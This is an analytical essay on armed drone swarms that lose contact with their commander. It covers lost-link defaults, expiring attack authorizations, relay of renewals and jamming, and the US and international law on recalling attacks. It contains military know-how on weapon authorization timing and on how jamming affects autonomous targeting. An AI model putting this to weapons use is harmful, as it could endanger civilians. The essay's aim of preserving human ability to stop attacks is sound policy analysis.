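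Fuel limits how long a drone can wait. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone at the far end of the strip, 120 kilometres from the station, needs 72 minutes to get home. If it has fuel for 100 minutes, it can circle for 28 before it must head back. Seeking contact uses less fuel than flying home, because the drone only has to come within 20 kilometres of the station, which takes an hour, or reach a neighbour that has a link. It then has to decide whether enough fuel remains to resume the search.

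Returning home has a mixed record among hobby drones, although it seems the most natural default. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) searched online discussions and found that "return to home" was the most commonly named cause of drones flying away. This is weak evidence, because people post about drones that disappear far more often than about those that come back.

An armed drone that flies home can also endanger its own side. The Department of Defense lists unsafe returns to base among its safety concerns. Preliminary reports in January 2024 suggested that American forces may have mistaken an enemy drone for one of their own coming back (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). If returning drones arrive unannounced, defenders risk either shooting at their own aircraft or letting an attacker through. Reserving a return route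 helps, as does letting operators set alternative recovery points, which the department advises.

Landing elsewhere avoids the base but leaves the drone behind. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a crew flew a Reaper, a large armed drone, for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing. The United States then destroyed it. The Reaper had lost engine power, not its communications link, but the aftermath would be similar for a drone that landed by default, except that its commander might not know where it was.

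### Defaults that went wrong

On August 2, 2010, US Navy operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than 1,400 kilograms, about 75 minutes after take-off. Its program should have brought it back to base, but "that did not happen as planned," a Navy spokesman said, as quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. It instead flew about 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal (2010). Another Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles (64 kilometres) from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

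The operator ended the incident by regaining control through a second ground control station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted flights and wrote a fix. It also pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since 2006, but those hours are weak evidence that the automatic return works, because it operates only when the link fails.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's Golden Horde test on December 15, 2020, showed a different failure, in which the radio worked but the instruction still didn't arrive. An F-16 released two Small Diameter Bombs that engineers had modified to work together. The bombs made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software applied rules of engagement that a planner had loaded beforehand, ranked the jammer below other targets, and picked the two targets with the highest priority.

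AFRL's account confirms that the new target locations never reached the bombs' navigation systems because of an "improper weapon software load", and that both bombs hit a preset fail-safe location instead. The laboratory was pleased with the communication and teamwork and understood the cause of the miss. It reported a successful test with four bombs in February 2021 and another with six in May, which met its three objectives, according to AFRL's account of the final flight. AFRL (2021) describes the software as letting weapons respond "without real-time human intervention".

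The default worked in the sense that the bombs fell where planners had decided they should. But if the lost instruction had been a cancellation, the bombs would still have fallen and hit something. An acknowledgment from the radio alone would have been misleading, because each bomb's radio had worked.

The clearest recent lost-link cases involve NATO's RQ-4D, a large unarmed surveillance drone that flies from Sicily. On November 11, 2026, VnExpress reported that one had signalled a lost control link over the Black Sea near Crimea (*UAV hơn 200 triệu USD của NATO đứt kết nối*, 2026). Nine days later, the Russian state outlet Vesti reported a fifth such loss that year (*Разведывательный дрон НАТО снова потерял связь над Черным морем*, 2026). The drone kept flying west to east and back at an altitude of about 18 kilometres. In July, Vesti had described one flying a square pattern near Crete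 while signalling link trouble.

Vesti relied on an unnamed air traffic source quoted by the Russian agency TASS, and gave no cause. The crews may have had a second link that worked. Still, the flights look like those of a drone continuing a programmed route, and by Vesti's account all the earlier ones ended with a landing at the home base. That is a good result for an aircraft with cameras, but an armed drone with the same default could have spent those hours following an outdated order.

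A small experiment shows why a drone needs an onboard fallback for stop commands. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026), researchers tested a drone's link on the ground in a university building and saw no reconnections. When they flew the drone in the same room on the same link, it reconnected 48 times and several commands timed out, including an emergency stop.

### Contact with other drones and contact with command

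A swarm can lose contact with its commander while its members can still communicate with each other. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) lists the failure of a ground-station link among the events that make robots start coordinating locally. Six drones behind a ridge, for example, may exchange messages every second and divide up a search while none of them can reach the station. If their software counts any message as contact, even one from another drone, their lost-link behavior never begins.

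Each drone therefore needs two timers. One measures the time since the drone last heard from its neighbours, which helps it avoid collisions and share out work. The other measures the age of the newest message from the commander, whichever drone delivered it, and only this timer should affect permission to attack.

A drone can't renew its authorization by hearing from a peer, because the peer may have no newer information. Two drones that both hold order 40 can confirm it to each other for an hour without learning anything about order 41. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) sets out a similar rule for teams of robots. If robot A has authority over B, and B over C, it doesn't follow that A has authority over C, and each request in a chain needs its own permission. The Department of Defense likewise recommends designing systems to fulfil valid commands only from whoever is authorized to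 control them. It lists a drone taking orders from other autonomous systems among its concerns.

If a computer at the station automatically renews the swarm's authorization every five minutes, the swarm stays armed even after the commander has been killed or has walked away. Renewal should require a person to confirm regularly that the attack should go on.

Links can work in only one direction, so for an authorization, a drone counts as in contact only if it can receive messages from the commander. A drone that the commander counts as lost may still be able to receive a renewal or stand-down order. If a drone can transmit but not receive, no order can reach it, even though it looks healthy to the commander because its position updates every second.

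Drones may relay a renewal to each other if they keep the commander's expiry time. For example, the commander issues a renewal at minute 30 that expires at minute 60. Drone A receives it immediately and passes it to drone B at minute 50, so B may attack only until minute 60. If B started a new 30-minute term on receipt, its permission would last until minute 80, and it could pass that later time back to A. If the two met often enough, they could keep each other authorized indefinitely after the commander stopped issuing renewals. The commander's signature prevents this as long as the drones check it.

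Because each renewal keeps its original time, distant members get less use out of it. In the random-meeting model, if the station issues renewals continuously, the newest one a typical drone holds is about 19 minutes old. A 30-minute term would leave that drone with 11 minutes, and a 60-minute term would leave it with 41.

### Expiring authorization

An expiring authorization ends at a set time unless the commander renews it. A drone that has received no renewal by then must stop attacking, whereas under an open-ended authorization it may continue.

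Let *E* be the expiry time of the latest renewal the commander issued, and *c* the most a drone's clock can lag behind true time. A drone may attack only if its clock shows a time before the expiry time it holds, which is never later than *E*. Its last permitted attack therefore happens no later than *E* + *c*. If the commander stops renewing at time *s*, attacks can continue for at most the remaining term, *E* − *s*, plus the clock error *c*.

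In the launcher search, suppose the station renews permission to attack every five minutes and each renewal lasts 30 minutes. The last renewal goes out at minute 40, just before news of the cease-fire, and expires at minute 70. If the clocks are accurate to a second, no drone has permission to attack after 70 minutes and one second, even if jamming blocks every copy of order 41. The original order 40 ran until minute 120, so a drone that never received the stand-down order could have attacked for 80 minutes into the cease-fire.

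A time limit on a drone's authorization works only if the drone's clock is reliable. Ordinary drift is negligible, but a restart or a false satellite time signal could set the clock back and extend the authorization. The drone should time the limit on an internal clock that outside signals can't turn back, and treat the authorization as expired if that clock has been interrupted.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework in which the commander sets a mission's area, period and classes of target in advance, and an onboard device checks these limits. The system's authority ends at those limits "whether or not command can reach it." A single revocation can reach only the swarm members that have a path to the commander, directly or over time, although the paper states that it will reach every member. The preset limits have to cover members without such a path.

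### Ending permission and stopping a munition

A weapon already diving at its target can't stop the instant its authorization ends. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) deals with the same problem in excavators. Its software gives each movement a lease, a single-use permission that expires and that the issuer can revoke. The software checks the lease when the movement starts, and a monitor checks it again at regular intervals while the machine moves. If the lease ends partway through, the monitor detects this within one interval, and the software then needs a little longer to plan and begin a safe stop.

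Unlike an excavator, which can usually hold its arm still, a munition has to come down somewhere, and past a certain point it can no longer turn away. If *f* is the time from that point to impact, the last impact could come as late as *E* + *c* + *f*. If the final dive takes 40 seconds, a weapon in the cease-fire case could explode 41 seconds after minute 70 without breaking any rule in its software. A commander who wants no explosions after minute 70 has to end permission to start a dive at least 41 seconds before then.

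Before the point of no return, the drone can break off if it checks its authorization throughout the approach. It also needs a safe place to go. The bombs in the Golden Horde test had a preset point for this, but a point that was empty when planners chose it may have people there an hour later. If a weapon can neither disarm itself nor reach empty ground, turning away may kill more people than hitting the launcher would.

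### How long the term should be

A short term stops a cut-off drone sooner after a cease-fire, but also stops it more often when the commander wants it to continue. A simple model quantifies this trade-off.

Suppose each contact with command, however brief, gives a drone permission to attack for the next *T* minutes. If the gaps between contacts average 20 minutes, and a gap is equally likely to end in any minute however long it has already lasted, the chance that a gap outlasts the permission is *e*^(−*T*/20). The same formula gives the share of flying time that the drone spends without permission to attack.

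If the cease-fire comes at a random moment and the drone receives the stand-down order at its next contact, it can keep attacking until that contact or until its authorization expires, whichever is sooner. The average time it can keep attacking after the cease-fire is 20(1 − *e*^(−*T*/20)) − *Te*^(−*T*/20) minutes, counting a drone whose authorization had already expired as zero.

| Term | Gaps that outlast it | Average time a drone can still attack after the cease-fire | Longest time |
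|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% | 8.8 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5% | 16.0 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 0.25% | 19.7 minutes | 120 minutes |
| No expiry | None | 20 minutes | No limit |

The 120-minute term hardly changes the average, because nearly every drone receives the stand-down order before the term expires. It is useful for stopping the rare drone that would otherwise carry on for three hours. The 30-minute term more than halves the average, but at any moment about four of the 19 drones can't attack even though nobody wants them to stop. With a 60-minute term, about one of the 19 is in that position. That looks like a reasonable compromise for this mission, provided that gaps in contact are random.

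An enemy can make many drones lose their permission in the same outage by jamming the whole swarm. If the jamming lasts 45 minutes, every drone with a 30-minute term loses its permission before the jamming ends. About 47 percent of drones with a 60-minute term also lose theirs, because they last renewed it more than 15 minutes before the jamming began. With a 120-minute term, only about 2 percent do.

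### Does jamming disarm the swarm?

One objection to expiring authorization is that an enemy who can jam for longer than the term can protect every launcher in the strip, without forging an order or shooting down a drone. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the researcher Burak Oktenli (2026) addresses this objection to weapons that lose permissions when conditions get worse. Oktenli answers that leaving full permission in place doesn't defeat the jamming either, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission."

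Oktenli proposes a graded loss of authority, in which a drone may lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay messages or return. It could keep permission to attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree about them. Letting drones continue to follow targets is useful because a swarm that has kept track of the launchers can resume quickly once permission is renewed, but it doesn't stop a launcher from firing in the meantime.

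Letting a drone keep attacking some types of target while out of contact is harder to justify. Several sensors can confirm that an object is a launcher, but not whether the commander still wants it destroyed. If the drone may attack launchers for two hours without a renewal, a cease-fire may take two hours to protect their crews. Graded authority therefore works best against errors in identifying targets, since it only makes stale orders expire at different times for different targets.

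Oktenli also wants a drone to regain authorization more slowly than it loses it. If a single clear reading restored authorization, a drone could switch back and forth between armed and unarmed, and an enemy could influence when it was allowed to fire. The gesture-control experiment supports the idea on a small scale, since requiring stronger evidence to grant authorization than to keep it reduced switching between modes from 78.5 to 15.7 times a minute. But if a drone needed two minutes of steady contact to regain authorization, two fast drones that pass each other in 72 seconds could never renew each other's authorization by relaying a message from the commander. Slow recovery therefore suits sensor readings, which can flicker, while one valid signed renewal from the commander should be enough to restore authorization.

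Commanders can also fit the term of an authorization to the mission. Two hours may be acceptable over an empty desert where the only vehicles are launchers, while ten minutes may be too long beside a town. For a drone due to spend two hours at the far end of the strip, the commander could choose a term that covers the planned absence. But the missions with the longest gaps in contact need the longest terms, so they have the weakest guarantee after a cease-fire. A commander who expects heavy jamming will be tempted to authorize the whole flight, which brings back the original problem. Legal limits on time and area may rule out the most generous terms, but commanders will still be under pressure to use the longest one allowed.

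Finally, the swarm can treat regaining contact as a task. A cut-off group whose authorization is about to lapse could send one member towards the station to fetch a renewal while the others keep watching their targets. That member would also bring back a stand-down order if the commander had issued one.

Distance limits this method. If a group is 120 kilometres from the station and radios reach 20 kilometres, the messenger has to carry the renewal across the 80-kilometre gap in radio coverage. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 48 minutes. A 60-minute renewal would have 12 minutes left when the group received it, and a 30-minute one would have expired on the way. Several messengers in rotation could keep renewals coming, but would leave fewer drones to search. If the enemy shoots the messengers down or jams the area around the station, the group still loses its permission to attack.

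## Whether a weapon that may miss its recall should be released

A simple argument against launching the swarm runs as follows.

1. A commander must be able to stop an attack that has become unlawful or unwanted.
2. A swarm that has lost contact may not receive the order to stop.
3. A commander should therefore not release a swarm that may lose contact with authority to choose its own targets.

The premise that a cut-off swarm may miss the order is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on what being "able to stop" an attack requires and why it should matter who chooses the targets.

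### Weapons that nobody can call back

Armies routinely use weapons that they can't stop after firing. A gun crew cannot recall a shell, which may fly for a minute or more. An intercontinental nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and its crew cannot cancel the attack during the flight. If commanders had to be able to stop every attack until impact, they could not use most artillery.

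Defenders of the argument can reply that a swarm acts for longer than a shell or missile, over a wider area and with more choice of target. Little can change during a shell's flight. More can change during a missile's 30-minute flight, but its crew knows where it will land. The launcher-search swarm flies for two hours and covers 1,200 square kilometres if its search strip is 10 kilometres wide. The commander doesn't know which vehicles the drones will find there.

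A weapon's ability to choose its own target matters because it leaves the commander deciding less before release. An officer who aims a missile at a bridge can check the bridge before firing, but one who authorizes attacks on any launcher in a given area has not checked any particular launcher. An order to spare one may therefore be the first human judgement about that target.

Weapons that find their own targets have existed for decades. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radars, as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. A weapon can identify a radar by its transmissions, but a launcher under a tarpaulin can look like a civilian lorry.

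Soldiers can miss an order to stop too. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on a Philippine island until 1974 because he believed the news of Japan's surrender was a trick. He gave up only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. Most soldiers in that position would eventually notice that the war had ended, or respect a flag of truce. A drone will do so only if someone has programmed it to recognize the signs.

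### The case for releasing the swarm

If the swarm stays on the ground, the launchers can still fire. The commander may then attack them with rockets aimed at their last known positions, and nobody can recall the rockets either. A drone that examines a vehicle before attacking it could well kill fewer bystanders than a rocket that hits an old position.

The enemy may also place fewer limits on its drones. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous. It can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Jamming helps the side with fewer restrictions if its drones keep attacking while the other side's stop.

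A rough calculation shows how strong this case can be. Suppose the 19 drones together destroy a launcher every 20 minutes on average, or six in two hours. In the random-meeting model, they spend a combined 355 minutes without the stand-down order after a cease-fire, enough time for about one unwanted attack. If a stand-down order is issued during 2 percent of missions, the swarm makes about one unwanted attack every 54 missions, and over those missions it destroys more than 300 launchers. If the drones had to hold their fire whenever they were out of contact, most of those launchers would survive, because contacts in this model are brief.

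The calculation assumes that every attack hits a launcher. It also treats all unwanted attacks as equally harmful, but one strike after a cease-fire could restart a war that kills thousands. Commanders are also more likely to cancel a mission when the drones have started hitting the wrong targets, which is when each further attack does the most harm.

Commanders can often estimate how likely their orders are to change. The military case for release is therefore much stronger over an empty desert at the height of a war than beside a town when negotiators are close to a deal.

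### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The legal duty closest to the argument's starting point is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting people in war. Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

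The article does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. In a 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, applies the duty mainly to those carrying out the attack, such as a pilot who sees that the target is wrong. A cut-off swarm has nobody in that position. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC concludes in its study of customary law that all countries must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such attacks.

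Suppose headquarters learns at minute 50 that a building on the target list is a clinic. The commander sends a revocation at once, but a drone that is out of contact attacks the clinic at minute 60. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57(2)(b) extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, the commander has not broken the article.

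A stricter reading starts with the earlier decision to send the drone where the commander might not be able to reach it. Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. On this reading, a commander who gives up the ability to cancel the attack would have to compensate before launch by setting a smaller area, a shorter authorization or a fixed list of targets.

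Both readings can be right, because they concern different decisions. Nobody can have a duty to send an order through a link that doesn't exist, but the commander still had choices before launch. Since software can easily enforce an expiry time, leaving one out altogether would be difficult to defend. The length of the term is more open to argument. Britain's definition of "feasible" takes military considerations into account, so a commander could argue that a shorter term would have let launchers escape.

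Whether a broad authorization to attack "any launcher" is acceptable depends largely on whether the whole mission counts as one attack or each strike counts as a separate one. If the mission is one attack, the commander can assess it once, at launch, but has to consider the civilians along the entire strip for two hours. If each strike is a separate attack, someone should assess each one, which no human can do while the swarm is cut off.

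Onboard software can help meet the duty to call off an attack. A drone could break off when its camera detects a red cross on a roof or a crowd around the targeted launcher, but it cannot detect that an unmarked building became a clinic that morning.

### When a cease-fire takes effect

A missile launcher remains a military target after a cease-fire, so Article 57 alone would not forbid an attack on it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 are more relevant. Article 38 requires each side to notify its troops of an armistice "officially and in good time", and fighting must stop immediately after the notification or on a date the two sides have set. Under Article 40, a serious violation allows the other side to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. A single drone attacking on an outdated order could give the enemy grounds, or at least a pretext, to do so.

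A cease-fire with a fixed start time can allow for slow communications. The armistice of November 11, 1918, took effect six hours after it was signed, which gave the news time to reach the front. Similarly, if every authorization in the launcher search expires at minute 70, and a final dive takes 40 seconds, governments that reach agreement at minute 40 could set the cease-fire for minute 71. The swarm would comply even if no drone received the stand-down order, and any drone that did receive it would stop sooner.

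To set that time, negotiators need to know how long the longest outstanding authorization lasts. People can die in attacks during the extra 31 minutes of delay. If the authorizations don't expire, even a long delay doesn't guarantee that the drones will comply.

### An hour for a drifting mine

Governments faced a similar problem with sea mines at the Hague peace conference of 1907, where China's delegate reported that mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War had killed five or six hundred Chinese people. The conference adopted a convention forbidding drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss their target.

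The people who lay a drifting mine cannot send it commands, so the convention requires the mine to become harmless on its own within an hour. If the same limit applied to the swarm, the hour would start at each drone's last contact with its commander. A drone that lost contact at minute 39 would have to be harmless by minute 99, which is 59 minutes into the cease-fire.

The one-hour limit for drifting mines does not transfer well to aircraft. In a current of four kilometres an hour, a mine drifts four kilometres in that time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in less than two and a half minutes. But a contact mine explodes against any ship that touches it, while a drone can at least try to distinguish a launcher from a bus. An hour could therefore be too long for one mission and reasonable for another.

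The convention also had a large loophole, because countries that did not yet have suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible. A 1996 treaty on land mines is more precise about reliability. It requires at least 90 percent of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

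If each of the 19 drones in the swarm had a cut-off with a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one drone stayed armed. With a failure rate of one in a thousand per drone, that chance would be about 2 percent.

The argument against release has a better starting point in the mine rule, which suggests that a commander must either be able to stop an attack or be confident that it will end by itself before circumstances change too much. A swarm that may lose contact should therefore not have open-ended authority to choose targets, though this principle does not require keeping it on the ground.

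### The Pentagon's rules in 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2012 and 2023 versions differ in ways that matter for a swarm cut off from communications.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and attack targets that an authorized operator has not already selected | No such rule |
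| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | It ends the engagement or "seeks" more operator input before continuing | It ends the engagement or "obtains" more operator input before continuing |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |

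The 2023 version drops the lost-communications rule from its opening policy section and does not include it in the sections on responsibilities, testing and senior review or in the glossary. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change".

That description is mostly fair on this point. The 2012 rule did not cover fully autonomous weapons, which generally needed approval from senior officials instead. The 2023 version still requires that approval for most weapons designed to choose their own targets in at least one mode. It exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. A swarm designed to start choosing which launchers to attack when its link fails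 fits neither exemption, so it would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

The 2023 revision removed a specific 2012 requirement that designers make sure a semi-autonomous weapon would not pick new targets when its communications failed. The 2023 version defines such a weapon by what it is "intended" to do, so a software fault that makes it pick new targets falls under the general rules on minimizing failures. Both versions list degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, but the 2023 version specifies that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

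Just Security gives an example in which the missing rule could matter. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group. An operator could select the tanks again if there were a link, but without one the software has to determine which tanks the operator meant. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake.

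In other respects, the 2023 version is stricter. A drone without a link can seek operator input but can't obtain it, so it must end the engagement if it can't keep within its limits. Losing contact alone does not trigger this requirement. Order 40 in the launcher search ran until minute 120, so a drone could attack for 80 minutes after the cease-fire and still be within its time and area limits.

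The limits must also be "consistent with commander and operator intentions", but the directive does not specify at what time. The drone complies if the phrase refers to the commander's intentions at launch, but stops complying at minute 40 if it refers to the commander's current intentions. The first reading seems more natural because officials have to verify these limits before anyone uses the weapon.

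One of the directive's ethical principles calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle sets no deadline, so a late command might satisfy it. It also may not apply to a missed recall, because a drone that attacks a launcher under an outdated order is behaving as its designers intended.

The definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon is more demanding, because it requires that operators be able to stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop order that arrives 25 minutes late meets that standard only if the drone could not have done unacceptable damage in the meantime. The launcher-search swarm would probably fail the standard without a short authorization period or some other onboard limit.

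### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

Congress should hear about any change even if the public doesn't. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. It must also notify them within 30 days if it waives the senior review because of an urgent military need, and give the reason for the waiver and its duration. These notices help Congress oversee the policy, but a swarm could fly many missions before Congress receives one.

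The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has two aims that could conflict in a denied environment. It requires military AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A commander can do neither while a swarm is out of contact. It also requires the government to ensure that no adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

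If jamming outlasts a drone's authorization, a Pentagon official could cite the memorandum's first aim as a reason to make the drone stop, or its second as a reason to let it continue. The updated directive would be the natural place to settle this, for example by stating that a drone that stops because its commander's time limit expired has not been disabled by the enemy.

The public also knows little about how the Pentagon applies the current rules. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss the review of specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. Outsiders therefore can't check whether reviewers have ever approved a weapon that chooses targets after losing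 its link, or with what limits.

### What Congress has proposed

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how the weapons select targets and a database of failures and near misses. That database could be valuable if it included cases where a stop order arrived late but no harm resulted, because the published swarm tests provide no figures on these.

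Some of the wording comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. The version published by the U.S. Congress requires a way to intervene or terminate only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A company could argue that a mid-flight stop command is not appropriate for a swarm designed to work without a link, which would weaken the requirement for the weapons that are hardest to recall.

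Kelly's bill also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed". But jamming is what prevents manual control of a drone on a distant mission. The requirement makes sense if the drone has a second, unjammed link or if a person is standing beside it. For a cut-off swarm, a better fail-safe would work without a person, such as by automatically ending the authorization.

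Another U.S. Senate (2026) bill, published by Senator Chris Coons, comes closer to that. It adapts the directive's limits on time and area. Under the directive, a weapon must be designed to stay within its limits and must stop or obtain new input if it can't. The bill joins these two requirements with "or", so, read literally, it would not require a weapon designed to stay within its limits to have a fallback for when the design fails.

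Both the Senate draft and the directive rely on "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force without it. But Basumallik and colleagues cite congressional researcher Kelley Sayler's view that a human can exercise this judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. If so, a commander meets the requirement at take-off, even if a stop order arrives late or never arrives.

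The House version is less specific. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. Naming the person responsible for stopping a swarm would be useful because that officer would have a strong reason to ask before launch how a stand-down order would reach the swarm, although the House text does not require a satisfactory answer.

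These provisions bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. The Senate committee approved its draft 18 to 9, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). According to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a motion to move towards debating the bill failed in the full Senate on July 14, when the 50 to 46 vote in favor fell short of the 60 votes required. A new motion to take up the bill followed on July 27.

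### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The ICRC has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to ban those that behave unpredictably and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and allowing use only where no civilians are present. It also wants human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation".

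The word "timely" makes this stricter than most of the American texts. A command that arrives after the attack it was meant to prevent is not timely, so a swarm that can miss its recall by 25 minutes would fail that part of the test. Because the ICRC proposes a combination of limits, a short authorization could partly make up for this, but the ICRC does not specify how much.

The ICRC's suggestion to allow only targets that are military by nature would also affect the launcher search. A missile launcher qualifies, but a supply truck may be military only because of how someone is using it that day. A cut-off drone can't receive word that the truck now carries food, so an order that adds trucks to the permitted targets is riskier than the original authorization.

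Governments have discussed such rules at the United Nations since 2013. In a 2023 report, a group of government experts agreed that countries should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Their later draft, known as the rolling text, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, 42 countries urged the group to adopt the stronger-sounding "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

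Neither phrase specifies what should happen when a link fails. A commander can still control a swarm that never receives another message if control means choosing the target types, area and duration before launch, but not if it means being able to change the outcome during the mission. The limits on duration and area are more useful here because a drone can obey them without a link.

On November 21, 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

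The experts could use those two years to address late commands explicitly. They could require a maximum time between each weapon's last valid authorization and its last possible attack, and require countries to test that limit with every link switched off. A single limit for all weapons would be hard to agree on, since an hour may be too long near a town and too short for a distant mission at sea. Countries could instead set the limit for each mission and record it before launch.
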